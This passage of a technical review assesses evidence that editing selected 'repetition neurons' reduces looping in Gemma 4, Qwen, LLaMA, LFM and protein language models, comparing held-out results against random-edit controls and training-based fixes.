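| Thinking | Loops before | Loops after | Loops that ended | New loops | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| On | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Both | 6 of 96 | 4 of 96 | 5 | 3 | 0.727 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the answers whose status changed. Here eight answers changed, five for the better and three for the worse. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time.

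Saying that the edit fixed five of six loops would be misleading, because most answers don't loop, and many loops would disappear even if the edit only changed the sampled text at random. A random change would also produce new loops at about the original rate, so counting new loops shows whether the edit prevents looping.

The neuron may still affect new prompts, since six loops are too few to detect a moderate benefit, and with thinking off the number of loops fell by half. But the paper's most striking finding, that reversing one neuron is enough, holds only for the prompts that the researchers used to choose that neuron. The edit they selected for practical use changes two neurons.

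### Did the choice of neurons matter?

A reduction on new prompts could still come from disturbing the model in general. To test this, the researchers drew five random edits for each model. Each changed the same number of units as the chosen edit, in the same layers and in the same way, but left the chosen units alone. In 26B, for example, each random edit switched off two experts in layer 21 and one in layer 22. The researchers ran all of these edits through the same held-out test.

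The chosen edit left fewer loops than any of the five random edits for E4B in both modes, for E2B with thinking off and for 31B with thinking on. It did not stand out for E2B with thinking on, but the unedited model never looped in that mode, so no edit could have reduced looping. It also did not stand out for 26B, so the test gives no good reason to think that the three experts chosen for that model are special.

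Beating five random edits is modest evidence by itself, because an edit no better than random would still come first among the six one time in six. Across the four models and two modes, the chosen edit came first in four of eight comparisons. Four or more first places would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but both modes of a model use the same edits.

Random edits often reduced looping too, so only part of the drop from 46 to 12 is specific to the chosen neurons. The gap between the chosen edit and the average random edit is a fairer measure of their effect.

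As in Hiraoka and Inui's experiments, random neurons may be a weak control because many of them are barely active. The comparison shows that the chosen neurons matter more than typical ones, but other sets might work equally well.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied edits that make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. They selected the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to their outputs. This worked far better than the same edit to 16 random heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each about as effective as training the whole model. The selected heads' initial advantage therefore came mainly from the choice of edit.

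The Gemma comparison has a similar gap. Lazaridis and colleagues searched over layers, numbers of neurons and operations to find edits that worked, but they drew the random edits once and tested them without a search. A stricter control would run the same search with random neurons on the selection prompts, then compare the best edits of each kind on the held-out prompts. If the random neurons did as well, the search would explain the success, rather than the attribution scores.

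### Rankings that change from loop to loop

The researchers originally identified the neurons using one or two looping answers per model. In the revised version, they captured six more loops per model and repeated the analysis. The layer whose removal most affected the loop never matched the layer they first selected.

The neuron rankings were also unstable, even between loops from the same prompt. The table gives the average agreement between two such loops. Spearman correlation compares the full rankings, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

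| Model | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| E4B | 0.056 | 9.7% |
| 31B | 0.122 | 20.5% |

These rankings are only partly repeatable. When the same model loops again on the same question, the two lists of 100 neurons share about 20, whereas two random lists of 100 from the 21,504 neurons in one layer of 31B would share about half a neuron on average.

Importance scores are often unstable in this kind of research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 Small across many inputs. Even when measured exactly, a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. When they used a fast gradient-based estimate, the variation often exceeded the average.

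Méloux and colleagues also resampled the data in GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models and checked which connections the methods selected. On average, 56% of the connections that appeared in either of two selections appeared in both. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a result stable. If the Gemma overlap is the number of shared neurons out of 100, the same measure gives about 5% for E4B and 11% for 31B. This comparison puts the Gemma rankings at a disadvantage, because each comes from one loop, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets. Averaging over many loops would probably increase the overlap.

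The scoring formula may add to the problem. It uses the gradient of the log-probability of the loop token, and this gradient shrinks as the model becomes certain. If q is the token's probability and L = ln(q / (1 − q)) is its lead over all other tokens, then for any activation a:

∂ ln q / ∂a = (1 − q) · ∂L / ∂a

The factor 1 − q is 0.5 at a position where q is 0.5, but only 0.00003 where q is 0.99997, as in E2B's loop on Scorpius. A neuron that shifts the lead equally at both positions therefore has a score about 17,000 times as large at the first. Because the score is summed over all positions, a few uncertain positions can determine the ranking, and these may differ between loops. Ranking neurons by their effect on L would show whether this explains the instability.

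This makes it hard to call particular neurons the cause of a loop. The three neurons in E4B affect looping, since zeroing them helped on new wordings and seeds and worked better than every random edit. But they were identified from one *Firefly* loop, and another loop would probably have suggested different neurons, perhaps in a different layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that a successful edit does not show that changing that component was necessary. Editing any of several sets of neurons may prevent the same loop.

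Lazaridis and colleagues accept this limit and base their claims on complete answers rather than on the scores. The instability is therefore a bigger problem for explaining loops than for reducing them.

### Shorter lists and unfinished answers

An answer without loops can still be bad, so the researchers also counted how many answers ended naturally and how many different entries each list contained. On the held-out set, the one-neuron edit in E2B reduced the number of natural endings from 90 to 81 of 96 answers and the average number of different entries from 50.4 to 45.8.

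Some of these answers ran to the length limit without looping. After the edit, 15 answers failed to end naturally, but the detector found only four loops, so at least 11 were unfinished for some other reason. Before the edit, at most six answers were unfinished without a detected loop. By this measure the edit did more harm than good, because it removed two loops but added at least five unfinished answers without one.

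General benchmarks show no statistically detectable loss for the selected edits, which is evidence against large losses but not small ones. TruthfulQA has 817 questions. If an edit switched 40 answers between right and wrong, the score would typically move by about six questions, or 0.8 percentage points, by chance alone, so a real loss of one point could easily go unnoticed.

### Longer answers

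The main tests' limit of 1,536 tokens is short for a model that reasons before it answers. On the three prompts that caused the most trouble, 31B finished about 3 of 24 answers within this limit, with or without the edit. Removing its loops did not help it complete more lists.

Lazaridis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with thinking on and limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They reused the original prompts about *Firefly*, *The Wire* and the constellations, so this was not a held-out test. In the two small models, loops fell at each limit from 6 to 1 of 24 answers in E2B and from 6 to 0 in E4B, and nearly all answers ended naturally.

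In 26B and 31B, the edits mostly replaced exact phrase repetition with repeated self-correction. The models kept making remarks such as "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over" until they ran out of tokens. The researchers call both failures "doom looping" when they arise from this kind of self-correction. Each row of the table covers 48 answers, combined across the two length limits. "Endless" means the model reached the limit without a detected loop.

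| Model | Repetition penalty | Tight or soft loops | Endless | All failures | Natural endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | none | 17 | 17 | 34 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | none | 10 | 29 | 39 | 9 |
| 26B, unedited | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 31B, unedited | none | 26 | 6 | 32 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | none | 12 | 26 | 38 | 10 |
| 31B, unedited | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 30 | 18 |
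| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 26 | 20 |

(In the last row, two more answers contained a detected loop but still ended naturally.)

Without a repetition penalty, both edits reduced loops but increased total failures. In 26B, a mild penalty alone cut failures from 34 to 19, and adding the edit lowered them only to 16. In 31B, the penalty alone made little difference, but combining it with the edit reduced failures from 32 to 26. These differences are less certain than 48 answers would suggest, because the longer runs added little new information: results were nearly the same at both limits.

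The researchers think the remaining failures come from missing knowledge. If 31B has not learned the title of the sixth episode of *The Wire*, stopping it from repeating a wrong title leaves it trying and failing to produce the right one. This explanation fits the self-correcting remarks, but the researchers did not test it directly. A direct test would put the correct titles in the prompt and check whether the edited model then finishes the list.

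The edit did a different kind of harm on the constellations prompt, where the unedited 31B could often give a complete list. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and no penalty, the unedited model listed all 88 constellations in five of eight answers, while the edited model did so in one. Before answering, the unedited model checked the end of the alphabet and noted that no constellation begins with W, X, Y or Z. The edited model usually skipped this check and got stuck correcting itself. With the penalty and the longer limit, each version completed the list in four of eight answers.

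Lazaridis and colleagues also tried to remove the endless self-correction in 26B. They found experts that were active around phrases such as "Actually:" and "Let's try again", and switched these off along with the original three. The late tight loops disappeared, but the model began to loop on the original Pokémon prompt, which had caused no trouble before. In five of eight answers, it got stuck on Zapdos. The researchers infer that these experts help the model check facts in general, so switching them off removes checks it needs. But they didn't test random experts for comparison, so the new loops could also come from switching off too many experts at once.

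## Whether the findings hold across model sizes and families

Researchers have looked for repetition neurons in models from six families, with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters. Editing the neurons they found reduced looping in most of these models. In LLaMA-2-13B, however, switching off repetition neurons shared by several languages barely changed the total number of looping translations. Results from one model are also a poor guide to how many neurons to edit in another, or in which layers.

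### Larger versions of the same models

Hiraoka and Inui repeated their experiments on Gemma-7B, a larger version of Gemma-2B. The repetition neurons in Gemma-7B are mainly in the last layer, and it lacks the clear group in the middle layers that Gemma-2B has. Ablating these neurons prevented fewer loops than in Gemma-2B, but amplifying them still caused many loops. The paper plots both results but doesn't give the numbers.

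Perhaps several groups of neurons in the larger model can each start a loop, so removing one group changes little. The ablation may also have been too small. Gemma-7B has 688,128 MLP neurons, so ablating 600 removes 0.09%, compared with 0.2% in Gemma-2B. Hiraoka and Inui suspect that a list of 300 neurons may be too short for larger models. Ablating the same share of neurons in both models would make the comparison fairer.

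The strong effect of amplification is hard to interpret, because amplifying last-layer neurons may make text repetitive without any copying, and most of Gemma-7B's repetition neurons are in that layer.

Hiraoka and Inui infer that the nature of repetition neurons depends on a model's size rather than its architecture. Two models are too few to show this, and Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B also differ in their attention. All heads in a Gemma-2B layer share one set of keys and values, whereas each head in Gemma-7B has its own. Repetition neurons get their signal from attention heads, so this difference could matter as much as size.

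They add that the weaker effect of ablation agrees with the translation experiments on LLaMA-2-13B. In those experiments, Wang and colleagues found changes in looping that ranged from a fall of 100% to a rise of 56%. The test-set sizes allow us to convert the percentages into approximate numbers of looping translations:

| Direction | Loops before | Repetition neurons off, basic selection | Repetition neurons off, shared by all languages | Translation neurons doubled, shared by all languages |
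|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| English to German | 29 | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| Chinese to English | 11 | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| English to Chinese | 159 | 153 | 160 | 103 |
| Total | 201 | 188 | 202 | 149 |

The 100% fall amounts to two translations and the 56% rise to six. Switching off the shared repetition neurons made no difference overall, although the same method had removed 22% of the loops in LLaMA-2-7B. The basic selection, the weaker method in the smaller model, did slightly better here.

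These counts assume that the paper mistakenly swapped the labels of the two Chinese-English translation directions. As printed, LLaMA-2-13B scores 30.8 BLEU from Chinese into English and 21.6 from English into Chinese, while LLaMA-2-7B scores 18.9 and 27.8. Correcting the swap makes the larger model about three points better in both directions. Using the labels as printed makes all the totals slightly lower but doesn't change the comparison between methods.

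The neurons in the last column serve as an unplanned control. Wang and colleagues chose them because they help the model translate correctly, and doubled their activations instead of setting them to zero. This removed 26% of the loops, more than zeroing either set of repetition neurons did. Nearly all of the reduction was in one translation direction, where the test set contains each sentence six times, so it may come from a few sentences. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that the repetition neurons selected in LLaMA-2-13B have a special role in looping.

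### Do larger models need larger edits?

In Gemma 4, the selected edits changed two neurons in E2B (0.0009% of all MLP neurons), three in E4B (0.0007%) and 1,062 in 31B (0.08%). Lazaridis and colleagues did not search the models in the same way, so these counts are not enough to conclude that loops depend on more neurons in larger models.

The paper reports inverting a neuron in E2B, which has a stronger effect than zeroing it, but reports no inversions in 31B. The small edits it reports for 31B used only neurons that ranked high for two prompts at once, and it gives no results for, say, the top ten neurons for each prompt.

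The size of the edit may also depend on how many kinds of loop it has to stop, since nearly all of E2B's loops occurred on one prompt, while 31B's occurred on three.

Models from other families do not fit a trend with size either. The researchers edited 100 neurons in LFM2.5-1.2B, which is smaller than any of the Gemma 4 models, and 100 in Qwen3.5-4B, which is close to E4B in size. In both cases, 100 was the largest number they tried.

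The benefit did not clearly shrink with model size. On the held-out prompts, loops fell from 6 to 1 in E2B (83%), from 18 to 2 in E4B (89%) and from 13 to 3 in 31B (77%). These reductions are similar, given how few loops there were. The weaker effect in Gemma-7B may therefore reflect the choice of neurons or the type of edit rather than a general rule about large models.

### A Japanese model

LLM-jp-3-1.8B is a Japanese model with 24 layers and 172,032 MLP neurons. In one of its loops, it lists the parts of a series in descending order. Part 5 is "the continuation of part 4", part 4 is the continuation of part 3, and so on. At part 0, the model generates a line describing part 0 as the continuation of itself, then keeps repeating that line.

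Hiraoka and Inui found the same layer pattern as in the small English models. On English Wikipedia articles, however, ablating even a fairly small number of repetition neurons raised perplexity substantially, while amplifying them hardly changed it. In the English models, amplification had done far more damage than ablation.

Hiraoka and Inui suggest that repetition neurons may be language-specific, and they cite as support that ablating the neurons damages English text and that amplifying them does not. But the first result implies that the neurons contribute to English text, whereas the second is supposed to show that they have little influence on it.

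A difference in scale could explain both results even if language plays no role. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually about 8. Setting it to zero then changes it about eight times as much as adding 1.0 does, so ablation would be much more harmful than amplification in any language.

Hiraoka and Inui did not report perplexity on Japanese text. If ablation also damaged Japanese text, the neurons would just be important for writing in general. A better test would use a model that loops in both languages. Researchers could rank its neurons separately on Japanese and English loops, then ablate the neurons from each list on text in the other language.

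The translation study offers some evidence that languages can share repetition neurons. In LLaMA-2-7B, switching off one set of neurons reduced loops in English, German and Chinese output. However, Wang and colleagues chose these neurons because they ranked high in several language directions, so other neurons could matter in only one language.

### Late layers in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B

Most of *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* is about LLaMA-3.1-8B, where ablating late repetition neurons severely damaged translation. Doan and colleagues justify focusing on one model by noting that earlier studies had found similar inner workings across models, but their appendix shows a large difference between models. The table summarises the changes in BLEU after they ablated 250 repetition neurons, across three source languages, with and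 without examples in the prompt.

| Model | Middle layers: average | Middle layers: worst | Late layers: average | Late layers: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.3 | −0.8 | −6.7 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Late ablation was no more harmful than middle ablation in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. In Qwen, when the prompt contained no examples, late ablation raised BLEU by 2.9 points for German translations and 2.1 for Chinese. These translations also became less repetitive, with Distinct-2 rising by 0.105 and 0.083. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, both measures fell.

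Sentiment classification scores changed little after late ablation in these two models. The largest drop was from 0.948 to 0.933, in Qwen without examples. In LLaMA-2-13B without examples, the score rose from 0.810 to 0.839. The appendix gives no random controls for these scores.

The advice to ablate only middle-layer neurons may therefore not apply to these two models. Whether ablating late-layer neurons is useful depends on how many loops it stops. Doan and colleagues plotted this for both models but did not state the numbers. If late-layer neurons have less influence in these models, ablating them would do little harm but would also stop few loops.

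Doan and colleagues found that in all three models, ablating induction heads and late repetition neurons together lowered recall on pattern items more than ablating combinations that included random components. But ablating the heads alone affected non-pattern items differently in Qwen than in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Qwen3.5-4B

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried their method on two models outside the Gemma family, Qwen3.5-4B and LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. Because Gemma's list prompts might not make these models loop, they searched for prompts that would in a collection from Antidoom, a Liquid AI project to train models out of looping. Qwen looped in 200 of 1,782 outputs and LFM in 27 of 4,992.

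The edit for Qwen was chosen in two steps. In a test on 32 prompts, zeroing 30 neurons in layer 12 worked best. In a further test on 108 prompts, inverting 100 neurons in the same layer worked best, cutting loops from 58 to 37. This second edit was then kept unchanged and tested on 400 new prompts.

On the new prompts, their own detector counted 74 loops before the edit and 42 after it. Antidoom's detector, which also finds long repeated passages, counted 181 and 104. Both counts fell by 43%, slightly more than the 36% drop on the 108 prompts used to choose the edit. Because there were so many loops, this is better evidence that the edit helps on new prompts than the results from any single Gemma model.

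Antidoom reports that the edit ended 111 of the 181 original loops but also started 34 new ones among the 219 answers that had not looped before. If the edit had only shuffled which answers looped, about 99 of those 219 would have looped, since the original rate was 45%. The edit therefore does make looping less likely.

The researchers report no random control for Qwen. Inverting 100 random neurons in layer 12 might also have reduced looping, particularly because they used a temperature of 0.01. This is close to greedy decoding, where a small disturbance can end a loop.

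After the edit, 166 of 400 answers ended naturally, up from 95. Of the 111 answers that stopped looping, 57 ended naturally and 54 still ran to the length limit. Scores also improved on several benchmarks, including school mathematics (from 88.2% to 95.2%) and yes-or-no reading questions (from 77.8% to 84.2%). This may be because the unedited model sometimes looped before it reached an answer, but Lazaridis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

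They compared the edit with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the training method from Antidoom. It builds examples from the points where loops begin and trains the model to prefer other tokens there. They generated 20,000 such examples for Qwen. These are the results on the same 400 prompts, with loops counted by Antidoom's detector:

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops | Answers that ended naturally | School mathematics |
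|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 181 | 95 | 88.2% |
| 100 neurons inverted | 104 | 166 | 95.2% |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 189 | 89.8% |
| FTPO, full training run | 26 | – | 15.4% |

Training removed every loop when the researchers stopped it early, but ruined the model's mathematics when they let it run to the end. It beat the neuron edit by much less at getting the model to finish answers than at removing loops. Of the 181 answers that had looped, 113 now ran to the length limit without a detected loop.

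In Gemma 4 E4B, by contrast, zeroing three neurons worked better than FTPO. It reduced the number of held-out loops from 18 of 96 to two, while FTPO left the number at 18, ending four loops and starting four new ones. The same procedure had produced only 2,080 training examples from this model. The better method therefore depends on the model and on how much training data researchers can collect from it.

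### LFM2.5-1.2B

The results for LFM2.5-1.2B are much weaker. Zeroing 100 neurons in layer 14 reduced loops from four to one in nine held-out outputs (p = 0.25). Five random edits of the same size left between one and four loops, so one of them did as well as the chosen edit. The score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 6.4 percentage points.

The loops in this model may also be unstable. Lazaridis and colleagues used 18 outputs to choose the edit and nine to test it, for a total of 27, the same as the number of loops in their original search. If these are the same prompts, the unedited model looped on only eight of the 27 when they ran it again, so most of the original loops disappeared without any edit.

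The neuron rankings were barely repeatable in either model. The average rank correlation between pairs of loops was 0.024 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.004 in LFM2.5-1.2B, lower than between loops from the same prompt in Gemma 4. There is therefore little reason to think that the individual neurons cause the loops.

### Protein models

*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* applies neuron ablation to protein models, which write one letter for each amino acid and can get stuck on a short pattern such as AGAGAG or on a long run of one letter. The researchers used ablation as a baseline for their own method, which adds a vector to the model's internal state.

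Their "neurons" are single coordinates of this internal state, not MLP neurons. Many parts of the model write to the same coordinate, so zeroing it removes the contributions of all earlier parts, whereas zeroing an MLP neuron removes only that neuron's contribution.

The researchers scored each protein for variety, where a higher score means less repetition, and for how likely it was to fold into a stable structure. Part of the variety score is the share of the protein outside runs of four or more identical letters, so a 100-letter protein with a single run of 20 gets 0.8 on this part. The folding score averages two confidence measures from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures.

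These results are for ProtGPT2, which generates proteins one token at a time, as a language model does. The ranges cover three protein databases that the researchers used to set up the interventions.

| Intervention | Variety, from scratch | Folding, from scratch | Variety, from a given start | Folding, from a given start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.728 | 0.621 | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| Neuron ablation | 0.718–0.734 | 0.610–0.615 | 0.827–0.836 | 0.701–0.709 |
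| Repetition penalty | 0.780 | 0.622 | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Added vector | 0.824–0.845 | 0.703–0.722 | 0.877–0.890 | 0.725–0.743 |

Neuron ablation made almost no difference in ProtGPT2, with changes about as small as the variation between random seeds. In ESM3, which fills in masked positions, ablation moderately improved both variety and the folding score when the model generated proteins from scratch. When it continued proteins from one of the databases, variety rose but the folding score fell. The researchers call such methods unstable.

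This result shows that removing units associated with repetition does not always reduce it. It is not a failed replication of the work on MLP neurons, because the units, the text and the type of repetition all differ. The success of the added vector also suggests that changing many coordinates can work where switching off a few does not.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the language model edits for which the papers describe a change in looping. Depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers. For Gemma 4, the loop counts are from the held-out test, and the last column gives the average number of loops after five random edits.

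| Model and study | How the researchers chose the neurons | Neurons edited | Depth | Change in looping | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four base models, 1.8B to 3B (Hiraoka and Inui) | activation difference | varied; 600 (0.2%) in the driveway example | all layers, most in the last | up to 25% fewer; 35% in Gemma-2B with tuned settings | removed fewer loops |
| Gemma-7B (Hiraoka and Inui) | activation difference | varied | mainly the last layer | smaller fall than in Gemma-2B | no number stated |
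| LLaMA-3.1-8B (Doan and colleagues) | activation difference, late layers only | 250 (0.05%) in the main tests | 80–100% | up to 40% fewer | no number stated |
| LLaMA-2-7B (Wang and colleagues) | attribution, shared across languages | 5 (0.001%) | 22–50% | 276 → 215 | none |
| LLaMA-2-13B (Wang and colleagues) | attribution, shared across languages | not stated | not stated | 201 → 202 | none |
| Gemma 4 E2B (Lazaridis and colleagues) | attribution, then complete answers | 2 (0.0009%) | 29–34% | 6 → 1 of 96 | 4.6 |
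| Gemma 4 E4B (Lazaridis and colleagues) | attribution, then complete answers | 3 (0.0007%) | 43% | 18 → 2 of 96 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Lazaridis and colleagues) | attribution, then complete answers | 1,062 (0.08%) | 60% | 13 → 3 of 96 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B (Lazaridis and colleagues) | expert use during a loop, then complete answers | 3 experts (0.08% of experts) | 70–73% | 9 → 6 of 96 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Lazaridis and colleagues) | attribution, then complete answers | 100 | layer 12 | 181 → 104 of 400 | none reported |
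| LFM2.5-1.2B (Lazaridis and colleagues) | attribution, then complete answers | 100 | layer 14 of 16 | 4 → 1 of 9 | 1 to 4 |

The percentages in the table measure different things. Hiraoka and Inui did not count new loops, so their count could only fall, while Wang and colleagues and Lazaridis and colleagues did count them. Each group also tested for loops in its own way. The 43% fall in Qwen3.5-4B therefore does not mean that its repetition neurons matter more than those in the small base models, where the fall was 25%.

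### Why the methods point to different depths

Neurons in the last layer rank highest by activation difference, but most neurons that researchers chose by attribution or by testing complete answers are in the middle of the network. One likely reason is that activations tend to be larger in later layers, which inflates the differences there.

The other methods have the opposite bias because they partly excluded the last layers. Wang and colleagues kept only neurons that ranked high in several language directions, which probably removed late neurons that promote words in one language. Lazaridis and colleagues tried edits only in layers 8 to 20 of E2B's 35 layers.

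In the 26B model, removing the MLP output of either of the last two layers clearly lowered the probability of the looping token. Lazaridis and colleagues did not follow this up because they attributed it to the final layers' general role in producing the next token. This is reasonable, but they did not test whether editing either layer would stop loops.

Several interventions near the end of a network have reduced repetition. Ablation in the late layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B stopped up to 40% of loops. The FTPO run that removed every detected loop in Qwen3.5-4B trained only the last five layers and the final output matrix. In the protein models, adding a vector worked best in the last two or three layers of ESM3 and the last third of ProtGPT2. Researchers can therefore stop repetition outside the middle layers, though editing the middle layers may do less damage in some models.

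Within Gemma 4, the edits are deeper in the larger models, at about 30% of the way through E2B, 60% through 31B and 70% through 26B. Other loops might have produced a different order, because the researchers chose the layers using only one or two looping answers per model, and the strongest layer was different in the later loops they analysed.

Applying both methods to the same model and the same loops would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Researchers could calculate the activation differences of the three neurons in E4B. If these neurons ranked low, selecting neurons by activation difference would miss some that matter. Researchers could also ablate the neurons with the highest activation differences in E4B's last layer and count loops in complete answers.

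### What other groups have confirmed

Neurons whose activity changes with repetition are easy to find in many models. Wang, Yang and colleagues confirmed this by training classifiers on 23 models.

Three research groups have also reduced looping by editing selected neurons. They worked on free text, translations and factual lists, and chose the neurons in different ways, so the basic effect is unlikely to be specific to one model or one test.

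None of these groups checked another group's neurons in the same model. Hiraoka and Inui worked on both studies that ablated neurons chosen by activation difference, so an independent test of that method would be valuable. LLaMA-2-13B is the only model that two of the groups examined, and they used different neurons and tests. A simple way to connect their results would be to apply Doan and colleagues' ablation to the translations that looped in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

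The evidence that it matters which neurons are edited is much less consistent. In the held-out Gemma 4 test, the models looped 46 times unedited, an average of 33 times with random edits, and 12 times with the chosen edits. The choice of neurons therefore accounts for about 21 of the 34 loops removed, or 46% of the original number. This additional reduction was 70% of the original loops in E4B, 60% in E2B and 43% in 31B. There was none in 26B, where the random edits did slightly better. The E2B figure is based on only six original loops.
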